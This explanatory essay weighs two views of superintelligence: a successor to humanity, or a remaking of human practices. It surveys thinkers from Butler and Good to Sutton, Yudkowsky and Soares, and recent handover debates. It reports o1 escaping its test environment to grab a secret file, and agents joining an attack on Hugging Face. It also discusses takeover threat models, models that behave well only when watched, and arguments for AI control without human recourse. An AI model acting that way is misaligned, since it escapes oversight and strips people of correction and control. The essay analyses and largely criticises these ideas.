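# Would superintelligence succeed humanity or remake human practices?

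## Two views of superintelligence and where they came from

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a system that includes AI, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they are trying. Some people who expect one think it would be a successor, an entity that takes over humanity's leading role, whether or not humans survive. Others think it would be made out of activities people already carry on, such as computing, networking and data work, and would change what those activities are and what they are for.

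A study from December 2026 bears on both views. More than 40 researchers, from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, followed 936 AI agents doing research for 12 weeks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running a program or sending a message. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, people chose the broad themes, and the agents picked the hypotheses, designed the experiments and published 936 studies. The agents exchanged scripts and criticism in 9,500 messages across 229 chat rooms they had created. In the last week, one of the laboratories started its own journal, with an editor that logged its own mistakes in public.

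People who expect superintelligence to succeed humanity see a population with its own meeting places and norms, perhaps the beginnings of a new species that still needs looking after. Those who expect it to remake human practices see chat rooms, scripts, peer review and retractions, all of which people invented, and a group of people deciding what the work should be about. In their view, programming, networking and data work have taken a new form.

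The second description relies on the idea of a practice, which is a shared activity with its own purposes and standards, such as programming or mathematics. Reinterpretation changes who carries out a practice, what counts as doing it well or what it is for, but the new activity still grows out of the old one. A discontinuity is a break after which earlier human practices no longer explain or constrain what happens. The agents' journal looks like reinterpretation as long as a scientist can read it, find the errors and say what would make a study better. It would be a discontinuity if the agents came to follow standards that no scientist could trace back to science, and nothing scientists did affected them.

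A definition of superintelligence can favor one of the two views from the start. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) defines it as more effective than humans in pursuing virtually every goal, which suggests that it has goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found that experts use the word for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, and sometimes for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. Both uses refer to an AI by itself. The phrase "or a system that includes AI" leaves room for a network of machines and people, which some of the writers below thought was the more likely candidate for superintelligence.

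### How the models learn and what they can do

Each agent runs on a language model, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, they feed it a large part of the human record, meaning the text, code, images and judgments that people have made. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment the person wrote a little more probable. After a very large number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a computer program or a proof.

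The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training program adjusts it according to a score. The score may come from people who compare answers, a method Amadori and colleagues credit for conversational systems such as ChatGPT. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it act, read the result and act again. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whose interviews are a main source for Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company has recently begun training some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another. The training material therefore comes from people at first, and later comes partly from what the systems try themselves. Whether this lets them outgrow the human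 record is disputed.

Progress has been quick. In February 2025, by a measurement that Amadori and colleagues cite, AI systems could complete tasks of about 15 minutes on their own. In July 2026, according to Understanding AI, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and organised themselves into teams without prompting. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Originality looks weaker, at least in the study of 936 agents, where a blind comparison found the agents' papers more rigorous and clearer than recent human ones but less novel. Of the human papers, 89 per cent introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, against 20 per cent of the agents'. Without direction, those agents drifted towards small models and minor variants of existing tests, so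 the result is poor evidence about what many agents can do when people set them to work on one hard problem. AI in late 2026 exceeds the best humans at some intellectual work, but that it will do so at nearly all of it is still a forecast.

### Machines as heirs

The English writer Samuel Butler put forward both views of machines in the same New Zealand newspaper, two years apart. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press* of June 1863, he applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that people were steadily giving machines a power of self-regulation that would serve machines as intellect serves humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he concluded. He expected humans to live on much as horses and dogs do, and to live well, because the machines would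 need people to feed them, mend them and above all breed them. Butler ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun. He also worried in the letter about the evolution of the tobacco pipe, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it.

Butler could not say how machines would reproduce without people. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that they would design one another. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He gave a fuller argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual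 activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a term that now covers any rapid growth in capability that occurs when AI improves its successors. The argument does not establish how far the growth would go, since improvements may get harder to find.

Good thought that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early, so he was not quite predicting that it would succeed humanity. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

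The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), dropped the proviso. He argued that humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. Machines are a product of that culture and do more each year to maintain it. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human biology is no longer needed. Moravec wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and found the prospect attractive. He based his expectation partly on extrapolation. In the essay *After Life*, he measured the gap between machinery and the mind by comparing the retina with computer operations that do roughly the same job.

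In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that succession would be a sharp break from the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such experiments even faster would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also rejected Good's idea of a docile machine, saying that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The analogy does not prove much, though, because people design AI systems and choose what to train them on, and rabbits had no such influence over humans.

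### Machines as limbs and partners

In July 1865 the *Press* printed a second piece by Butler, which *Canterbury Pieces* reprints as "Lucubratio Ebria". In it he rebuked "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as living things and expecting them to triumph. He now argued that machines are extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ that a person puts out in wet weather, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. People are in turn the children of the plough, the ship and the printing press, so tools remake their users. Butler thought they do so unequally, and that the rich man, with so many more limbs to command, is a more highly organised creature than the poor one.

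In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to depend on each other like the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live apart. He had kept a log of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding papers, converting units and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but used it to propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He also pictured a network of "thinking centers" joined by fast communication lines, a decade or so before anything like it existed.

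Licklider wrote one of the founding texts of the partnership view, but he did not expect the partnership to last. In the same text he conceded, as the successor view holds, that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that people and computers might work together for 15 years, or 10, or 500 before then, with people setting the goals "at least in the early years".

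In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, asked where the intelligence of a computer system is. He looked in the program, then the machine commands, then the circuits, and found no single place that held it. He concluded that intelligence comes from organisation. He applied the same reasoning to a person at work, who thinks by means of language, artifacts and methods learned through long training. When a computer joins that arrangement, the whole arrangement becomes more intelligent, including the human. In this sense, Engelbart wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing became slow, large and clumsy. He inferred that a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed different records, calculations and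 ideas. That is plausible, but his experiment shows only that an unwieldy pencil makes writing harder.

Engelbart's research plan was self-reinforcing, like Good's intelligence explosion. He proposed to start by making programmers more effective, then use that gain to pursue the next one. Unlike Good's process, in which machines improve machines, Engelbart's plan relies on people to make the improvements and keeps them as part of the system being improved.

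Both views appear in Vinge's work. Only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a computer that "wakes up" by itself. The others are large networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, and that the internet might reach superhuman intelligence first. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but came to doubt it because it could create a sinister elite and would start from creatures with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition. Today the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues for succession, while Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi treat AI as a social technology, a systematic way of organising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy.

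### Three questions that come apart

Much of the debate conflates three questions: where a superintelligence comes from, whether it acts on its own, and what role it leaves for people. The third question is about human centrality, which is the degree to which people cause, direct and understand what happens, and count morally.

Moravec and Engelbart largely agree that thinking machines are the product of a long accumulation of human culture. Moravec expects that culture to continue without people, while Engelbart makes people part of the system, so a human origin alone does not guarantee people a continuing role.

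It does not settle the question of agency either. OpenAI trained its agents to cooperate, but they formed teams without being told to. With a swarm, it can be unclear whom the question is about. Good (1962) remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. One could ask whether a single agent, the group, or the group together with the people who chose its themes acts independently, and get three different answers.

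People can also lose their place to a system that never rebels. Pueyo's thought experiment supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and that firms then use it in markets with hardly any political limits. The earnings that firms keep are

RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is what they produce from natural resources R, labour L and capital K (intelligent machines included), w is wages, i is the return paid to households that own capital, δ is the wearing out of equipment and g is net taxes. Firms that keep more grow faster and crowd out the rest. Competition therefore pushes down whatever leaves the firm. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to zero if machines do all the work. The owners fare no better, because a firm that pays no dividends outgrows one that does. Pueyo allows that some human labour might survive, since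 machines use scarce materials and people do not. The experiment removes almost every political and technical obstacle by assumption, so it is no forecast. It does describe a superintelligence that grows entirely out of an existing human practice, with no plan to seize anything, and leaves even the rich without a role.

Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and overpower every rival, from an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect everyone to lose control. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Even if the first builder does keep control, everybody outside the winning state or company may still lose their say.

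People can also take part in a system without directing it. Licklider had already noticed control systems in which the remaining operators did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and he refused to call that symbiosis. Vinge imagined a gentler outcome for people who chose to stay as they were. They would still count morally and be treated well, perhaps even appearing to be masters of godlike slaves, but they would not direct anything.

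## Superintelligence as humanity's successor

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He still expected this outcome but now seemed to accept it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI understood it in much the same way. Musk did not say what should become of people afterwards.

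Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity or take over from it. A person can hold this view without predicting that AI will do so, and vice versa. David Shapiro, a former successionist, still thinks in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that machines are bound to surpass people at practically everything, because people always want a better machine than the one they have. But he doubts that machines will replace humanity. He argues that nobody would invest in a product that abolishes its customers, and that people with a superintelligence at their disposal might prefer becoming healthier and more beautiful humans to giving up being human. This is a fair argument against anyone replacing humanity on purpose, but it is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one task after another without anyone deciding to replace humanity.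 Shapiro considers that possibility too, but says only that he is not convinced.

Predicting that superintelligence will succeed humanity does not show that succession would be good, but some people use the prediction to cut short that argument. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, considers the response that AI is coming anyway and everybody should celebrate it, and suggests that this replaces a moral question with mere decree.

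### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In September 2025 he gave a four-step argument for succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that dominates, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
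2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps, which was generous.

Step one of Sutton's argument is true as a description, but states can block a technology without agreeing about how the world should be run. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments with very different views on that question agreed to phase down the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be far harder to block, because those chemicals had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage. Still, Sutton needs the narrower claim that states cannot agree to block superintelligence,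 and he does not argue for it.

In step two, figuring out how intelligence works could mean understanding it or just building it. Succession requires only building it, and developers have made a lot of progress on that without understanding much of what goes on inside their models. The argument could therefore hold even if researchers never understand intelligence, but Sutton's reason for welcoming AI depends on their understanding it. He describes humans, animals and plants as "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without knowing how they work. He expects people to understand the intelligence they design, so that they can change it in ways and at speeds that replication does not allow, and he expects the machines to go on to design others. He calls this the age of design. Today's language models are closer to his replicators than to designed intelligence, since a company can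 copy one as often as it likes without knowing how it works. Sutton might agree, because he thinks language models are a dead end and expects real intelligence to come from learning from experience, but that would mean the age of design has hardly begun.

Step three has the best evidence. No known law of physics limits intelligence to the human level, and game-playing programs have already surpassed it. Patel brought up AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and the later AlphaZero, which would beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero was better because it used no human knowledge and learned purely from experience. The example is decent evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping place, but weak evidence about intellectual work in general, most of which has no score as clear as Go's. Whether people might choose to stop at the human level anyway is part of step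 one.

The argument depends most on step four, which is also its weakest step. It looks right across species, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and not the reverse, but it looks doubtful among humans. The cleverest people do not usually command armies, and Sutton remarks later in the interview that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. It is hard to believe that the few who do have influence got it by being the most intelligent. Power among humans also depends a great deal on office, ownership, loyalty and force.

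In *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, Scott Alexander describes one way AI could make a would-be tyrant less dependent on other people. A would-be tyrant today needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to obey orders, and both groups can refuse. Once AI does both jobs, a small group could take over, perhaps an elected president and a few friends. In this scenario, the machines' intelligence gives power to whoever commands them. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. Resources help with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system will tend to gather more of them.

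Sutton called the four things "clear and sure to happen". Small doubts add up, though. Someone who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, supposing that the steps before it hold, should give the conclusion

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about two chances in three. That is high enough to worry about and a good way short of inevitable. The conclusion is also very broad. Because it includes augmented humans, a world run by people with computers in their heads would confirm it as well as a world run by machines.

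After saying what he expected to happen, Sutton discussed how people should feel about it. He asked listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", from which designed beings are one of four great stages in a history that runs from dust through stars and planets to life. He thought people could choose whether to count those beings as part of humanity. They can see the beings as offspring and be proud of what they achieve, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about is a choice.

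Patel answered that kinship alone is not reassuring, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a new generation of them. When Sutton said that he found the present state of the world pretty bad and was therefore open to change, Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too. He wanted people to treat AI as sensible parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning its career. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he called it very important that any change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because nobody can decline a succession that is inevitable. Few successionists would want to put the question to a vote. Torres reckons that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people alive would decline, though that figure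 doesn't come from a survey.

### Expecting a successor and trying to prevent it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept something close to steps three and four and work against step one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human being. Their argument does not assume that the machine would be malicious or conscious.

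The argument begins with training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a model, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI, as opposed to crafting one. Training also favours systems that succeed at hard tasks, which takes persistence, so the resulting system behaves as though it wants things. Their example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. A server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. The model found an opening in the system running the test, started the server itself and retrieved the secret file from it.

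Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that what a system ends up wanting will differ from what its trainers rewarded. They compare training with natural selection, which favored human ancestors who had surviving children. It produced creatures that like sweet food and sex, and once those creatures were clever enough, they invented sucralose and contraception. Nobody could have foreseen sucralose by studying the selection pressure. A superintelligence would likewise have options that its training never covered, and it would use them to get strange things that nobody intended. Few of those things would be easiest to get in a world full of free and flourishing people, who use up energy and matter and might build a rival machine. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They do not claim to know how, but a beginner can be sure of losing to a good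 chess program without being able to predict any of its moves.

The main dispute is over how well the comparison with evolution applies to AI training. Natural selection worked through one crude signal, with no means of inspecting what it produced. Developers choose the training material, question the model, examine its internal workings to some extent and retrain it when they dislike what they find. But they can only correct what they notice, and they may miss problems in a model that behaves well only while people are watching. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves without prompting, which counts against the view that current training reliably produces what developers ask for. Their behaviour was still far short of an AI trying to take over the whole planet. The argument supports a serious risk of displacement much better than it supports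 the title's certainty or its "everyone".

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would halt the race, monitor large collections of AI chips and back the ban with force if necessary. If such a treaty were workable, the first step of Sutton's argument would fail and the others would not matter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the machine that replaces people to fill the reachable universe with things of no value to anyone, and they do not see it as an heir. But Yudkowsky started out trying to hasten superintelligence, and he still thinks a superintelligence with the right goals would be very good.

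### The moral case for a successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory and has held a symposium on AI successors, also worries that humanity's successor could be worthless. By a "worthy successor" he means a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He measures value by "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza and uses for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going, such as shells and language. He thinks humans have only a small sample of the possible powers, and that keeping humans in charge forever would stunt the rest. But he does not want companies to build whatever they can as fast as they can, because he thinks a machine that felt nothing, or that stopped developing new powers, would be a dead end. He wants governments to coordinate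 to avoid that outcome.

Faggella's guests often share this outlook. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. Faggella subtitled their conversation, *Martin Rees*, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". It would be hard to establish that machines are conscious, because no one has a test for machine consciousness that most researchers accept. Even if they were conscious, the claim that we should step aside would need a separate argument, since we don't step aside for dogs, which are also conscious.

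Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gets its argument from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, launched the movement online in 2022 with a few others. They drew on the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, who had studied what it costs in heat for matter to organise itself. England (2013) derived the inequality

ΔQ/(kT) + ΔS ≥ ln[π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

Here a system passes from state I to state II, for instance from one bacterium to two. ΔQ is the average heat it gives off to surroundings at temperature T, k is Boltzmann's constant, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy in units of k, and the two π terms are the probabilities of the change and of its reversal. If a change is far more probable than its reversal, the right-hand side is large, so the system must have given off a lot of heat or become more disordered. Two bacteria practically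 never turn back into one, so growing the second must release at least a certain amount of heat. England also suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to fall into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it.

Verdon and his colleagues extended this to civilisations. They argued that life, markets and minds spread because they are good at finding and using free energy, and that more intelligent civilisations will be even better at it. They called this tendency the "will of the universe", proposed to go along with it, and declared no particular allegiance to biology. But the inequality sets only a lower limit on the heat that a change gives off. It does not imply that matter tends to maximise that heat. Forest fires and stars also dissipate a lot of energy, and no one thinks this makes them fit to succeed humanity. Even if the universe did have such a will,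 it is unclear why it would need a movement to help it, or why human desires would not be part of it.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that humanity ought to engineer its own extinction and leave the planet to artificial creatures. He starts from the principle that if people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He then supposes that it will become possible to create artificial creatures with whatever bodies and minds their makers choose, so their makers could give them better lives than humans have. Because the planet's resources are limited, what humans use is not available to these creatures. The argument does not require killing anyone, because a generation could stop having children.

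A few symbols, which are not Shiller's, make it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. Say that a human life uses resources c_H and contains well-being w_H, that an artificial life uses c_A and contains w_A if it contains any, and that p is the probability that artificial creatures feel anything at all. If the aim is the greatest expected total of well-being, and the costs of the change are small, replacement wins when

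p · (w_A / c_A) > w_H / c_H

Suppose an artificial life is ten times as good as a human one and uses a tenth of the resources. Then the left-hand side is larger as soon as p exceeds 1 per cent. The formula therefore implies that humanity should give way to machines even if there is almost a 99 per cent chance that they feel nothing, which many people will take as a reason to distrust it. Shiller would probably have to require near certainty that the machines are conscious before humanity gives way to them.

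His principle also adds up well-being across whoever exists. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and creatures that nobody ever makes lose nothing, so the reason for replacement mostly disappears. Even someone who accepts adding up well-being can ask why humans have to go altogether. If the replacements need so little, or can live somewhere other than Earth, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to eight billion humans.

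### Purposes, facts and better judges

The journalist Sigal Samuel examined the assumptions behind ideas like these in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026). She defines successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution, and that restraining it would be wrong because it could become morally superior to humans.

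Calling superintelligence the "next step" assumes a purpose, which is one of the assumptions Samuel identifies. Evolution produced both minds and tapeworms without aiming for either. Unless the universe is heading somewhere, events simply follow one another, and there is no next step that anyone could fail to take. Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe and Verdon's appeal to the will of the universe both depend on some such purpose.

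She also objects to the step from "is" to "ought". David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about how things are to statements about how they should be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Even if intelligence has increased for four billion years and will go on increasing in machines, it follows that this is good only if more intelligence is better, which is the premise successionists and their opponents disagree about.

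Moral superiority, the last part of Samuel's definition, does not obviously give anyone a right to rule either. Shapiro argues against Faggella that replacing humanity would be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy of preservation and beyond redemption, and he asks by whose standard it would be judged so. Even if machines were superior, he sees no reason why they should therefore take over the cosmos.

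*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), gives the best reply, which drops the cosmic story and argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could make them better. Evolution limited how kind and honest people are, but it need not limit machines. Machines could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to act during an intelligence explosion, when a threat might develop faster than humans can make decisions. The blogger wants AIs that revise their values when they meet a good moral argument, since permanently fixing twenty-first-century values might lock in a dreadful mistake that hardly anyone can see yet. This reply openly makes a moral claim, that the best available judge should make decisions because good decisions matter.

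Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control to AIs only under certain conditions. People should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should have stable preferences and a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. Philosophers might judge whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. The blogger also responds to the worry that such AIs would discover moral truths no human could live with. On many philosophical views, the blogger argues, what is really valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection, so people already have a reason to want it. If nothing is really valuable, the AIs can only produce an improved version of human values.

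This meets Samuel's objections about purpose and facts, but it is unclear how people would know when the AIs were right. The plan assumes that AIs will sometimes be right when they disagree with people. People would then have to tell a moral discovery from a training fault, using judgment that the plan treats as inferior. Bentham's Bulldog compares the arrangement to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and the blogger says a full handover would give AIs control of the legal system. After that, nobody could dismiss them without their consent. The blogger also acknowledges that the estimates behind the urgency are guesses. They hold that a world without handover would have less than a tenth of the value of a careful compromise between moral theories, which would in turn have less than a tenth of the value of the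 best world.

Power might also pass to machines as a matter of rights. A commentary carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) argued that a machine with values of its own would be a person, and that imposing human values on it would amount to advocating slavery. That would establish a claim to freedom, which is different from a claim to govern. Bentham's Bulldog connects the two by arguing that digital minds could be extremely numerous, so if each had a vote, they would soon make nearly all the decisions, in full accordance with liberal principles. But people cannot manufacture voters at present, and one vote each would mean something quite different if a company could copy a digital citizen a million times before an election.

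### Speciesism and "one of us"

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a long argument at a party between Musk and Larry Page, a founder of Google. Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being "speciesist", of treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. The philosopher Peter Singer had made the word famous in arguments about animals. He compares favouring humans just for being human with racism and sexism, and thinks a creature's characteristics, such as self-awareness, are what count.

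Bernard Williams answered Singer in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published after Williams's death. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he argues that they have no special unimportance to it either, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. People who feel insignificant because of the size of the galaxy make the same mistake as those who thought they were at its centre. So people who put humans first can mean that humans matter more to us, the group having the discussion, without claiming that humans matter more in absolute terms.

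Williams has to explain how preferring human beings differs from a racist's preference for white people. He points out that racists and sexists, once they had to justify themselves, rarely stopped at "he's black" or "she's a woman". They gave further reasons about intelligence or character, which were false and served to keep the system going. But people treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. When they hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without first checking whether the victims can reason or use language. The preference therefore does not depend on a bad theory that someone could expose. Williams admits that this does not prove the preference innocent. A critic could answer that a prejudice nobody can even give reasons for must be a very deep one.

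Williams's argument answers Page up to a point. Page's charge against Musk depends on a neutral standpoint from which carbon and silicon look alike, and if Williams is right, no such standpoint exists. But Williams also relies on a difference between animals and oppressed human groups. Williams says these groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas other animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one, so humans will always be their trustees. A language model can generate a request for a justification, though it is unclear whether anything in it wants the answer. If a superintelligence did want one, humans could not satisfy it with the kind of justification they give each other for how they treat animals.

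Bernard Williams anticipated a version of this argument. Near the end of his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagines wise, fair-minded and benevolent visitors from space who conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe would be better off without humans. He argues that someone with no human prejudice ought to consider helping them. Williams thinks the remaining question is which side you are on, and that there is nothing shameful in answering it as a human being. His defence of loyalty allows people to refuse to be replaced, whatever the visitors have calculated, but it does not allow them to treat the visitors however they like.

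Parents reason in the same way when they would not exchange their child for a cleverer and kinder one. But some successionists use this argument themselves. Moravec called his book *Mind Children*, and Sutton speaks of machines as offspring, which encourages people to feel the partiality toward them that they feel toward descendants. If "us" includes machines, preferring one's own kind is no longer a reason to oppose succession. However, people do not normally acquire children by deciding to call something a child. Adoption comes nearest, but adoptive parents intend to look after the child and do not expect the child to displace them.

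### Replaced by machines or turned into them

Torres thinks the word "successionism" is misleading. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026) distinguishes two groups who want something posthuman to inherit the world. One group wants autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace people as an invasive species displaces native ones. The other wants people to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds into computers. Many in the second group strongly object to the first. A journalist who writes only about AI successionists will therefore miss the second group, which in Torres's view makes up most of Silicon Valley.

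Sutton's conclusion covers both sides of this split, since it accepts "augmented humans" as readily as machines. The difference matters to the people concerned, because someone who hopes to be uploaded expects to be there for the future, while someone who hopes for a worthy successor does not. Whether an upload would be the same person or a copy with the dead person's memories is an old and unsettled question. If it would only be a copy, being transformed in this way would be much the same as being replaced.

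Torres goes further and calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", which is harder to accept. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Neither remark expresses a wish for the species to end, and Torres allows that Amodei would probably never say such a thing in public. In Torres's account, most of the second group think that posthumans should take over from the biological species, though some only imply it. Others want posthumans to exist but not to replace ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres infers that they are pro-extinctionist too, on the grounds that coexistence is totally implausible because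 ordinary humans would be useless and would use up resources that posthumans could put to better use.

That inference assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them. Humans have wiped out many species that were in the way, but they also pay to protect wolves and whales that do nothing for them. Which of these is the better guide to how posthumans would treat humans depends on how hard the posthumans had to compete with one another. Pueyo's model, in which firms cannot afford to pay even their owners, suggests that under enough competition posthumans would not keep humans who were of no use to them. So Torres may be right about where coexistence would lead, but it does not follow that those who hope for coexistence want it to fail.

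Both groups also need the claim that posthuman life would be better. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) calls this the Posthuman Beneficence Argument. He holds that it is the only morally compelling reason anyone could give for becoming posthuman, but questions it. One difficulty is that if the change is small enough for present-day humans to judge that it would improve their lives, the result may not be very posthuman, but if it is so large that their standards no longer apply, they can no longer judge whether it is an improvement.

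Scott Alexander has complained of being misunderstood in a similar way. In *Against Against Handover* he separates "true successionism", in which AIs kill people or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which people put aligned AIs in charge because that serves people best. He regards the state as a service provider. He thinks a city should let robots collect the rubbish if they do it better than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. One difference is that a city can cancel its contract with rubbish collectors but might not be able to remove AI legislators.

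Even if AI treated everyone kindly, a handover would make it humanity's successor in the sense that it would take over humanity's leading role. Many of the people building AI say they do not want a handover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic has disowned what Dean Ball calls a "silent consensus" in favour of it, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor the others. Barak's scheme needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every other alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

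## AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies

Sutton welcomes succession and Yudkowsky wants to prevent it, but both see AI as something that could take over. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that this view is fundamentally mistaken. Evans has since turned to societies of AI agents, while Farrell and Shalizi took the argument further in May 2026. They think seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error, roughly like attributing desires to a library.

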